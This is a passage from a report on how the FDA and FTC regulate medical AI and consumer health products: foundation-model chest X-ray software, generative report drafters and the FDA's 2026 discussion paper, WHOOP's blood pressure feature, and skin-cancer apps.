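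A narrower exemption would be easier to justify. It could cover only findings that a radiologist can confirm from the image, on the same kind of scan that the maker's earlier product reads. It could also require that results from many hospitals go to an independent registry. Someone would have to pay for the registry and for finding out which patients had the disease. The College warned that small practices lack the resources for such checks and would have to take the maker's word.

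## Chest X-ray software built on foundation models, and AI that drafts reports

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In September 2026 DeepHealth, the maker of Mammo Risk, announced FDA clearance for Chest XRay, a program built on a foundation model. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) as detection software (CADe), like many X-ray programs before it. The same kind of model can also write a radiology report in free text. As of early December 2026 the FDA does not appear to have authorised any product that does this, and it is still working out how to test such products.

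### How a general model becomes an ordinary device

DeepHealth trained its model on a large volume of chest X-rays to teach it general visual patterns. The product uses the model for a fixed list of four kinds of finding: nodules, consolidation (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung), abnormalities in the middle of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs, such as a collapsed lung. European customers already use a version of the same model, which analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). DeepHealth calls its product one of the first of its kind cleared for chest X-rays (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

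Aidoc, an Israeli maker of triage software, has described in its submissions how it narrows a general model to particular findings. It locks the general model, called CARE, and then fine-tunes it, meaning it trains the model further on scans that people have labelled as showing or not showing a finding such as appendicitis. The resulting algorithm scores each scan for each finding and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. The general model may have learned to recognise many other things, but the user sees alerts only for the findings on the list.

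A product like this fits easily into the existing system, because the FDA reviews the finished device and its intended use. Aidoc announced that its first clearance for such a product was for a new version of its rib-fracture program, retrained using the general model. This appears to be the submission that the FDA received on 15 November 2024 and cleared 26 days later. The predicate was Aidoc's old program, and the company stated that the two versions differed mostly in their training and accuracy.

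### What the makers tested

The table compares the tests that supported that clearance with those that supported a broader one, which the FDA issued on 7 January 2026. The broader product checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent findings, including appendicitis, blocked bowels, pelvic fractures, and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys.

| | Rib fractures | Eleven CT findings |
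|---|---|---|
| Scans | 308 from five US sites | 280 per finding, 1,769 in all, from six US sites |
| Reference standard | Three senior radiologists | Three senior radiologists |
| AUC | 0.972 (0.955–0.990) | 0.974 to 1.00, depending on the finding |
| Sensitivity | 95.2% (89.1–98.4) | 94.0% to 99.3% |
| Specificity | 95.1% (91.2–97.6) | 95.7% to 99.3% |
| Average time to alert | 41 seconds | 45 seconds |

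Both products met their goals of an AUC above 0.95 and at least 80% sensitivity and specificity. These were standalone tests on stored scans, which are normally all the FDA requires for triage software. About a third of the scans in the rib test showed the condition (three or more fresh fractures), as did about half of the scans used to test each of the 11 findings. Alerts will be wrong more often in an ordinary hospital, where these conditions are rarer. Aidoc's predictive values for the rib program imply that it assumed a prevalence of about 10%, at which 68% of alerts would be correct.

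The 11-finding product has 11 chances to raise a false alarm on a scan that shows none of the conditions. About 24% of such scans would get at least one alert if the software's errors on different findings were independent, and about 4% would if the errors all fell on the same scans. Aidoc reported accuracy only for each finding separately, so the true figure is unknown.

The company also tested four other thresholds for each finding. At the most specific of these, the software would raise false alarms on between 1% and 4% of scans without any of the conditions, but sensitivity would range from 88% to 97%. A hospital worried about too many alerts might reasonably accept that tradeoff, since a radiologist reads every scan.

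Aidoc's submission for the 11 findings is dated 17 September 2025, so the process took less than four months. A second clearance in 2026 covered four more conditions, including a collapsed lung and fluid around the heart, according to the FDA. At least for triage software, this weakens Harrison.ai's argument that the FDA forces makers to seek clearance for a few findings at a time. Detection software is harder to get cleared because its makers must show that doctors read images better with it.

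ChestView US, which the FDA cleared on 27 February 2025, gives some idea of what that involves for chest X-rays. The French company Gleamer, which DeepHealth has since acquired, made the software, and it marks the same four kinds of finding as Chest XRay. In a reader study of 240 cases, it raised emergency doctors' AUC by 0.158 and radiologists' by 0.057, according to Innolitics. Chest XRay may be a successor to ChestView, but the ChestView study doesn't show what the foundation model adds.

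### Software that drafts the report

A radiologist's report describes what the images show, compares them with earlier scans and often recommends what to do next. Aidoc's First Read drafts this text from a chest X-ray, and Harrison.ai's software also uses the patient's earlier images, earlier reports and clinical history. The exclusion for decision support doesn't cover either product, because both analyse images.

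In 2026, both products received the breakthrough designation, which Congress created for devices that could diagnose or treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. A company with the designation can agree on study designs with the FDA early and gets priority review, but it can't sell the product until the FDA authorises it under the usual legal standard. The FDA grants the designation when it reasonably expects a benefit, often before the company has done its main study.

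Only 16% of devices with the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation have been authorised, according to the company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. Some designations are recent, so the share eventually authorised will probably be higher. Harrison.ai has 510(k) clearance for two of its four designated devices, but its report drafter is still investigational.

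The company's early evidence consists of two results. In a pilot reader study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In an internal test on 14 important findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed.

The time saving is large and is what hospitals want from these products. The 63% figure is much weaker evidence. R2 made a similar claim for ImageChecker, which then brought no clear gain in clinics. A finding in a draft helps only if the radiologist believes it. Neither result measures how often radiologists approve a draft with a mistake they would not have made themselves, which is the important question.

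No medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive covered the subject after the FDA's August discussion paper. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, may be an exception, depending on how a generative AI device is defined, but it doesn't draft radiology reports. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a language model handles UpDoc's conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions.

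### Why a test of fixed findings does not work for free text

Nobody can list every mistake that a written report might contain. For example, an AI drafter might write this for a chest X-ray: "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, unchanged since March. No follow-up is needed." The nodule may not exist, or it could be a different size, be in the other lung, or have grown. There may have been no scan in March, and the patient may need follow-up. By comparison, a program that gives yes-or-no answers for four findings has only 16 possible outputs for an X-ray, so a test can cover all of them.

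A single accuracy figure would not show which mistakes in a report are serious. Putting a nodule in the wrong lung could send a surgeon to the wrong side, while measuring it as 8 mm instead of 9 mm would rarely matter. Correct reports also vary, because two good radiologists will describe the same X-ray in different words and may reasonably recommend different follow-up. The FDA has suggested using the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician, as the standard for comparison.

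A generative model may also produce different text each time it analyses the same X-ray, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. If it makes a dangerous mistake on a particular image in 1 run out of 20, a tester who runs the image once has a 95% chance of missing it. The tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A maker can often turn off the randomness, but the draft might still change if, for instance, the earlier reports arrive in a different order.

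Finally, the model may change without the device maker's involvement. Aidoc and Harrison.ai built their own models, but another company might rent one from an AI developer that updates it for reasons unrelated to radiology. A predetermined change control plan assumes that the device maker decides what to change and when. The FDA shares these concerns. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency thinks tests designed for limited inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative devices.

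### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA set out its ideas in a 30-page discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and asked the public 26 questions about them. The agency stresses on the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither final nor draft guidance and proposes no change in policy.

The agency suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that independence has four levels. The consequences range from limited to severe. The table uses invented examples to show what the four levels could mean for radiology reports.

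| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | The software fills in the size of a nodule that the radiologist has marked |
| Action-directing | The software drafts a report that recommends a CT scan |
| Action-taking with a professional's supervision | The software orders the CT scan once the radiologist agrees |
| Fully autonomous | The software files a normal report that no radiologist has read |

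The seriousness of the medical condition can affect risk more than how independently the software acts. In the FDA's examples, which Innolitics describes, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, although both only provide information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

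First Read and Harrison.ai's software would probably count as action-directing. The FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive, and the same reasoning would apply to the label "draft for review". A draft that describes an X-ray as normal encourages the radiologist to move on to the next patient. Still, a radiologist can check the draft against the image and correct it. The FDA notes that patients usually can't check an output, so products for patients, such as chatbots, may rank higher on the second axis.

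A general chest X-ray drafter belongs near the severe end of the consequences axis. Many of its mistakes would be harmless, but it could also miss a collapsed lung or a feeding tube in the airway. A maker could lower the risk by limiting the product to a narrower job, such as follow-up X-rays of healing rib fractures. The risk also depends on how carefully radiologists check the drafts. If they start approving drafts after a quick glance, the software will be close to autonomous, regardless of its label.

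The FDA has not said what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). For now, a company can use the grid to think about risk, but not to determine which studies to run.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency assessment" for generative devices, in which a maker would run benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. New doctors are assessed in a similar way. Medical schools can't test students on every patient they will meet, so they give exams, and hospitals then supervise the new doctors' work.

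The agency lists ten areas for benchmarks. They cover safety, clinical skill, how well the device copes with different patients and inputs, and, for software that carries out several steps by itself, how safely it does so. A maker would choose the areas that suit its product. For a report drafter, useful benchmarks might include:

- whether the draft gives the same findings when the software analyses an X-ray ten times;
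- whether measurements and comparisons with earlier scans are right;
- whether the draft expresses doubt about a faint shadow instead of calling it pneumonia;
- whether the software brings urgent findings to the radiologist's attention without treating everything as urgent;
- whether results are equally good for different groups of patients.

The FDA would test the finished product, not the foundation model alone, because the instructions, the patient records and the software around a model can all affect the draft report. The agency also warns that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, that most models may already score close to the maximum on it, or that its cases may not resemble ordinary patients.

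The FDA describes five options for the second stage. A maker could test the device on stored patient data, run it silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

Silent running looks useful for testing software that drafts reports. The software could draft a report for every X-ray for several months without showing it to anyone, and the maker could compare the drafts with the reports that radiologists signed. This would show how often drafts for ordinary patients contain mistakes, including kinds that no benchmark covers. It wouldn't show whether radiologists notice those mistakes, because they never see the drafts. Given what happened with mammography software, drafting software should also have to pass a reader study in which some of the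 drafts contain serious mistakes.

The FDA asks how many cases such studies should include. If a maker checked 300 drafts and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a hospital that reports on 50,000 X-rays a year would get 500 dangerous drafts. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, experts would have to check about 3,000 drafts and find no dangerous mistakes.

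Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks a more basic question is how a maker should set requirements for a product whose output varies, since without requirements the maker has nothing to test against.

### Monitoring, and the model underneath

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring after sale, MedTech Dive reported. Makers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the model and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a young company. Monitoring, it says, can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics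 is paid to help such companies through FDA review, but its point about unpredicted failures is right.

The FDA rejected a similar trade when it refused Harrison.ai's petition four months earlier. Report drafting is a somewhat better candidate because radiologists leave a record of their corrections. A hospital can compare each draft with the signed report and count how often radiologists removed or added a finding, whereas a radiologist who ignores a mark from detection software may leave no record. But a radiologist who signs a draft unchanged may have missed the same thing as the software, so independent reviewers would have to check some of the unchanged reports. A hospital that saw fewer corrections over time also couldn't assume that the software was improving.

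If the device relies on another company's model, the maker also has to know when that model changes. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that monitoring may need to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own software. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help. For example, a contract might guarantee the maker access to one fixed version and several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it, so that the maker has time to repeat the benchmarks.

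The FDA also suggests voluntary master files for foundation models. A developer would give the agency confidential information on the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer announces updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

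Master files would spare device makers from describing a model they didn't build and can't inspect. But the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Medical devices are probably a small part of the business of a company that sells a general language model. A device maker that builds its own model, as Aidoc and Harrison.ai did, avoids the problem but has to pay for the training.

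### What commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, compared with about 45 on Harrison.ai's petition.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. This is reasonable for a product's overall accuracy, which no single radiologist can measure, but harder to apply to an individual report. A radiologist who signs a draft has confirmed that it is correct, and if the maker took all the blame for mistakes, radiologists would have less reason to read drafts carefully. But a maker that advertises a 49% time saving shouldn't be able to argue that radiologists ought to have spent longer checking.

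Business groups mostly worry about rigid categories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to think about risk but opposes using them as a new classification system. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could easily place similar products differently. It also warns that if requirements rose sharply at a category line, makers would design products to stay just below it.

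The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs, because passing a general exam might suggest that the software has a doctor's judgement. This seems right for software that drafts reports, since a model could do very well on questions about lung disease and still confuse left and right on an X-ray.

The American Medical Association (AMA) had already called for risk-based oversight before the paper came out. In an earlier round of comments on generative AI, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

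### Models built by hospitals

Hospitals could also build their own software for drafting reports. In October 2026, Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, made a proposal on models built by academic hospitals. Unlike companies, these hospitals hold years of images together with the signed reports and often the later diagnoses, and they can test a model on the same patients and scanners it will be used with.

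The law is less clear for hospitals that build their own models than for companies. The FDA requires a 510(k) before a device goes into commercial distribution, and a hospital that uses its own model only on its own patients isn't selling anything. If it licensed the model to other hospitals, it would look much more like an ordinary manufacturer. The risk to patients doesn't depend on whether the model is sold, and a hospital may be no better than a company at noticing its own mistakes. One reasonable approach would be lighter review while only the hospital that built the model uses it, provided that outsiders check samples of its reports, and full review once other hospitals start using it.

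### Legal authority and the wait for guidance

The FDA deliberately left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but the controls after sale may need new authority. She adds that the agency has previously said data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this.

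The doubts may matter less for the first software that drafts reports than for later products. Existing devices don't write reports from images, so its maker would probably have to file a De Novo request, and the FDA could then make monitoring one of the special controls for the new category. It did something similar when it required makers of retinal software to train operators. Before granting the request, the agency would still have to find the device reasonably safe and effective, so monitoring could add to the evidence but not replace it.

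Draft guidance on generative AI is on the FDA's priority list for fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. Covington had warned in August that a formal policy might take months or years. The FDA took more than five years to get from a discussion paper on change plans to final guidance, and meanwhile companies looked at the plans it authorised to learn what it would accept. If Aidoc or Harrison.ai wins authorisation before the generative AI guidance is final, the special controls for its product will probably become the working rules for other companies.

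## WHOOP's blood pressure feature: where a wellness claim becomes a medical claim

In May 2025 WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, announced Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure from light signals at the wrist. The FDA called the feature an unauthorised medical device in July 2025, loosened its policy in January 2026 and dropped the case in June. The band takes no images, but companies that sell apps for photographing skin or estimating body fat rely on the same distinction between wellness products and medical devices.

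Wearers calibrate the feature once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. While they sleep, the band records their heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats and patterns of blood flow, and the software uses these to estimate their blood pressure each morning. WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature as FDA Officially Drops*.

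### The exclusion and the FDA's two tests

In 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device to exclude software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", as long as the software is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. The exclusion covers only software, such as a program that logs workouts.

The FDA has a broader policy that also covers hardware. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the latest version of its guidance, the agency doesn't intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product is a device or, if it is, whether it meets the device rules. To qualify, a product has to pass two tests.

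The first is wellness intent. A maker can claim that its product helps with fitness, sleep, stress, weight or self-esteem without mentioning a disease. It can also mention a disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits affect it. For example, it may say its product promotes exercise, which "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". In FDA's *Step 3*, part of an online questionnaire for software makers, the agency accepts only claims that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic disease or "may help living well with" it.

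The second test is whether the product is low risk. It must not pierce the skin or sit inside the body, and it must not use a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could hurt people if left unregulated. A laser that promises to rejuvenate the skin fails this test, even though its claim is about appearance. The FDA also asks makers to consider whether the agency already regulates products of the same type.

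A product that passes both tests may still be covered by the law. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that Congress excluded only software with no link to disease. The FDA is choosing not to enforce its rules for all other wellness products, and it can change that policy.

### The warning letter

WHOOP met FDA officials twice in May 2025 and set out its legal position in writing on 2 June. The FDA sent its *Warning Letter* (2025) on 14 July. Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025) remarked on how quickly the letter came, barely two months after the first meeting. The timing was also politically awkward, because less than a month earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, as Gonzalez, Petrikovsky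 and Newberger recounted in *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025).

The FDA mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a company that sells the estimate intends a medical use even if it never mentions a disease. The agency noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels didn't mention diagnosis either. It rejected the wellness exclusion for the same reason, finding that the feature was not "unrelated" to disease.

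The FDA said the feature would also fail the second test. If the band gave falsely low readings to someone with high blood pressure, that person might feel reassured and go untreated. A doctor who then measured a high value might attribute it to nerves, an effect called white coat hypertension. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so the patient would have little reason to doubt the band until a stroke or heart attack.

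### WHOOP's defence

WHOOP answered that the feature helps members understand how their bodies respond to daily life, much as the band's breathing and heart-rate measurements do. It said the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy, and it pointed to the feature's intended use. Its website carried a disclaimer that the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions", which The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* reproduced. In August the company refused to switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

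The FDA didn't yield at first. In September 2025 it told the public that devices measuring blood pressure fall outside the wellness policy, according to Troutman's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*.

Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, criticized both sides. She thought the FDA's theory was too broad, because weight is as closely associated with diagnosing obesity as blood pressure is with diagnosing hypertension, yet shops sell bathroom scales without FDA oversight. She also thought WHOOP relied too heavily on disclaimers. The company had advertised "medical-grade" insights, needed a medical device to calibrate the feature, and sold it only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that the FDA had cleared.

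The comparison with scales shows that a link between a measurement and a disease can't be enough by itself to make a product a device, because then hardly any measurement of the body would qualify as wellness. But it doesn't answer the FDA's point about risk. A person can check a scale against any other scale, but few people will notice that an overnight blood pressure estimate is ten points too low.

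### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products to allow them to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose. The product must measure without piercing the skin, and its maker must intend the readings solely for wellness. If the numbers look like those that doctors use, the maker must have validated them.

| FDA's example | Wellness intent? | Low risk? |
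|---|---|---|
| Wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery | Yes | Yes, if the maker has validated the blood pressure values |
| Wearable that estimates blood glucose through a microneedle to show the effect of food, not for people with diabetes | Yes, if the maker has validated the values | No, because it pierces the skin |
| Wearable that measures electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin in elite athletes | Yes | Yes, if the maker has validated the values |

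The first example is very close to WHOOP's product, but the FDA attached limits. The policy does not protect a maker that refers to diagnostic thresholds, claims "medical grade" accuracy, guides treatment or offers the product as a substitute for an authorised device.

A wellness product may suggest that the user see a doctor, but it can't name a disease or call a reading abnormal. At a public meeting on 11 February, FDA officials applied this rule to a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, a threshold that doctors use for an abnormally fast heartbeat. A product may send an alert at that point, saying that the heart rate has been high and that the user should ask a doctor if this is unexpected. But it can't give 100 as the threshold, name the condition, or use alert colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

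The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), the agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the feature "as modified", and that the decision covered no other product or later change. The FDA didn't describe the modifications, but a company spokesperson called them "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. The band is still called WHOOP MG, short for "medical grade", although the name may refer to its FDA-cleared heart-rhythm feature.

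### Was the change a good one?

Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, defended the revision by saying that companies whose products only provide information should not need FDA regulation. Troutman considered the new position more faithful to the agency's policy because it depends on what the maker intends. The change could also benefit health, because some people who already wear a wristband for running might discover high blood pressure years earlier than they otherwise would.

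The FDA's concern in 2025 was about falsely low readings, which give no warning, just as stroke software sends no alert when it misses a blockage. Karow asked what harm there was in people with high blood pressure getting a rough idea of it, since they would probably seek proper testing if they saw warning signs. That argument applies only when the device gives a high reading.

Suppose a wearer's true systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers, is 140, and the band's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, so that about two-thirds of its estimates are within 8 points of the truth. About one estimate in ten would then be below 130, the level at which American guidelines define blood pressure as high. If the errors vary from night to night, the wearer's average will still look high. But if a cuff reading at setup was 15 points too low, the band could show a normal pressure nearly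 every morning.

The FDA relies on validation to address this risk but has set no specific standard for it. The maker can do the testing itself and doesn't have to publish the results, though the agency encourages publication and may ask for a summary. The FDA also says in the guidance that coverage by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

Unlike WHOOP, Aktiia and Apple obtained 510(k) clearance, Aktiia for a blood pressure monitor without an inflatable cuff and Apple for a feature that notifies users of possible high blood pressure. Clearance lets them make medical claims that WHOOP can't, but a customer comparing the devices may not notice the difference.

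The limits on wording probably also do little to protect users. A band is allowed to display 150 over 95 but not to explain that doctors would call this high blood pressure. Users can look that up in seconds, but those who most need the explanation are the least likely to do so. The FDA was right to abandon the idea that measuring blood pressure is always medical, but it should have required makers to publish their validation results so that doctors could judge how much weight to give the readings patients bring them.

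### Three claims for one skin app

The Congressional Research Service notes that the revised guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, so makers of apps that analyse photographs have to reason from examples about wristbands and exercise.

The wellness exclusion doesn't mention images, whereas the decision-support exclusion rules out software that analyses medical images. Whether software qualifies for the wellness exclusion therefore depends mostly on what its maker claims it does. A phone app that only takes photographs can also easily pass the low-risk test if its maker makes no claim about disease.

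If a company sells an app that photographs the user's skin every month, the code and photographs could be the same whether the company makes a wellness claim or a medical claim.

| Claim | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Track how your skin looks" | Not a device | The claim concerns appearance and mentions no disease |
| "Notice changes in a mole" | Depends on what the app does | Storing photos for a doctor is treated leniently; judging the mole probably is not |
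| "Spot signs of melanoma" | Regulated device | The app looks for a disease |

The first claim resembles the FDA's example of a product that exfoliates the skin to make it smoother and softer, which the agency classes as a wellness product because its claim relates to self-esteem. The app could also score redness or wrinkles, as long as the company didn't present the score as a sign of skin disease.

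The third claim also clearly falls under FDA regulation, because the FDA's list of products it regulates includes software that analyses an image of a skin lesion and assesses its risk for the user. In March 2026 the FDA issued a final order on skin-lesion software, but the category is for software used by physicians trained in diagnosing skin cancer. A consumer app has different users, so its maker probably couldn't rely on those products as predicates.

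The second claim is the hardest to classify. If the app only stores dated photographs for the user to show a doctor, it probably falls under a separate leniency policy. In *Step 7*, FDA says it likely won't enforce the device rules for apps that document or send pictures of skin lesions to supplement a consultation. But if the app compares the photographs itself and reports that a mole has grown, it is analysing one patient's images and giving that patient a result.

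The company could argue, as WHOOP did, that it only reports a measurement, but this argument is weaker for moles. Blood pressure varies with sleep, stress and training, so people may have reasons to follow it that are unrelated to disease. Someone who monitors a mole is nearly always worried about cancer. The FDA's theory of inherent association, which went too far for blood pressure, fits moles quite well.

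A wellness claim can mention cancer. For example, the FDA accepts as wellness a program that reminds people to keep their skin out of strong sunlight, which "may help reduce the risk of skin cancer". The claim is about a habit, and the program doesn't assess anyone's skin.

### Body fat from a scan

The same reasoning applies to software that estimates body fat. "Follow your body fat as you train" is a fitness claim, but "Find out whether you are obese" is a medical one, because the FDA's wellness policy specifically excludes claims to diagnose obesity. "See whether your body fat puts you at risk of diabetes" is probably medical too, since the software would be rating the user's own risk of a disease instead of encouraging a healthy habit.

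The rule is unclear for a maker that wants to mention diabetes in a milder way. FDA officials said at the February meeting that wellness products with disease-related claims do not sense physiological parameters. But the slides for that meeting, *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), make an exception for sensing products whose references to disease meet the policy. A camera that estimates body fat seems likely to count as a sensor, since the FDA's own example is optical sensing. If it does, the safest course is to leave diabetes out.

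Whether a product passes the low-risk test also depends on how the scan is made. An app that works from phone photographs adds no physical risk, but a scanner that uses X-rays fails the test because of the radiation. Congress put no risk test in the exclusion for wellness software, so a program that only reads the resulting scan and reports body fat purely for fitness might fall outside the device definition, even though the scanner remains a device.

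FDA officials took a similar view of software that gives wellness advice based on readings from a separate glucose monitor. But according to the agency's questionnaire, software that analyses data from a medical device is a likely focus of regulation. A company would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on the exclusion.

### How the FDA proves what a maker intends

A company can't settle its intended use by declaring it. Under 21 CFR 801.4, even the way it distributes the product can count as evidence. The warning letter to WHOOP shows how the agency uses such evidence:

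- **Advertising.** WHOOP's website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and said that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep". The FDA read the second phrase as a sign that the feature was meant to identify high blood pressure, although Karow thought "higher" could simply mean above the wearer's usual level.
- **Design.** The app showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge, which the FDA took to indicate a target range. Karow objected that many fitness products use such colours for heart rate.
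- **Disclaimers.** The FDA gave WHOOP's disclaimer little weight, because the product still produced a blood pressure estimate.
- **Use.** The agency cited evidence that people were monitoring their high blood pressure with the feature, but it didn't say how many.

The last kind of evidence is weak by itself because a company can't control what every customer does. It would count for more if the company knew about the use and encouraged it, for instance by publishing a customer's story.

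The skin app could run into the same trouble even if the company claimed only that it tracks how skin looks. A red ring around an irregular mole would suggest that the mole was dangerous. Advertisements shown to people who searched for "is my mole cancer" would suggest a medical purpose, as would an app store screenshot showing a dermatologist. The company could remove the ring and the advertisements without changing the algorithm, much as WHOOP kept its feature after changes that it called purely visual.

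## Skin-cancer apps and chatbots: image reading sold directly to consumers

In the early 2010s, people could buy a phone app called MelApp or Mole Detective and photograph a mole. The app rated their risk of melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, as low, medium or high. The FDA had not authorised either app, but the agency that stopped them was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Consumers can now show a mole, an X-ray or an MRI scan to a general chatbot, and it is much less clear who is responsible for the answer.

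### The FTC's case against two mole apps

Mole Detective cost up to $4.99 in the Apple and Google app stores. In February 2015 the FTC charged the marketers of Mole Detective and MelApp with deception. The FTC could make its case without proving that the apps gave wrong answers, by showing that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for claiming that the apps judged melanoma risk accurately, even at an early stage. According to the FTC, MelApp's owner, Health Discovery Corporation, also claimed that its app was scientifically proven to be accurate.

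Both apps suggested that worried users see a doctor. Mary Engle, who ran the FTC's advertising division, said the advertisements as a whole still gave the impression that people could use the apps for diagnosis, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC fines marketers of two apps that claim to detect melanoma*.

Health Discovery Corporation paid $17,963. With the payment from Mole Detective's original developer, the February settlements totaled just over $20,000, Dolan reported in *FTC fines two melanoma risk detection apps, MelApp and Mole Detective*. Avrom Lasarow, whose company took over marketing Mole Detective in 2012, settled later that year. The FTC suspended his $58,623 judgment because he couldn't pay it. The marketers also had to stop claiming that any device detects melanoma unless they had scientific evidence, which Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles with Health App Marketers for Unsubstantiated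 Melanoma Detection Claims* describes as human clinical testing. Both apps left the market, and this condition mattered more than the money.

One of the five commissioners, Maureen Ohlhausen, voted against the settlements. She argued that the FTC should not assume people take an app's marketing to mean it replaces a doctor, and that too strict a standard of evidence could hold back useful health apps.

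An app that assesses a mole for cancer is also a medical device, so the FDA could have acted, but it did not appear to have taken any enforcement action against either company, according to Arent Fox's *FTC Targets Mobile App Makers over Cancer Detection Claims*. The FTC's legal task was simpler because it didn't need to decide whether the apps were devices or what evidence such devices require. But it could act only after people had bought the apps, and it never reviewed the algorithms.

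### How well apps judge a mole

The early apps had hardly been tested. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) found nine studies of such apps published up to April 2019. One study tried MelApp on 35 moles and other pigmented spots. The app could not assess 14, and only two of the remaining 21 were melanomas. Another study tried five apps, including MelApp and Mole Detective, on 15 images. These studies included too few cancers to estimate an app's sensitivity.

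SkinVision, an app sold in Europe, had the best evidence. It caught 80% of the malignant or premalignant spots (95% confidence interval 63% to 92%) and correctly cleared 78% of the others (67% to 87%). Freeman and colleagues expected worse results in ordinary use, because clinicians had taken the photographs and mostly chosen which spots to photograph. In a later prospective study, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented spots. The app rated 27 times as many of them high risk as dermatologists did, and its AUC was only 0.62 to 0.72, according to the review *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases*.

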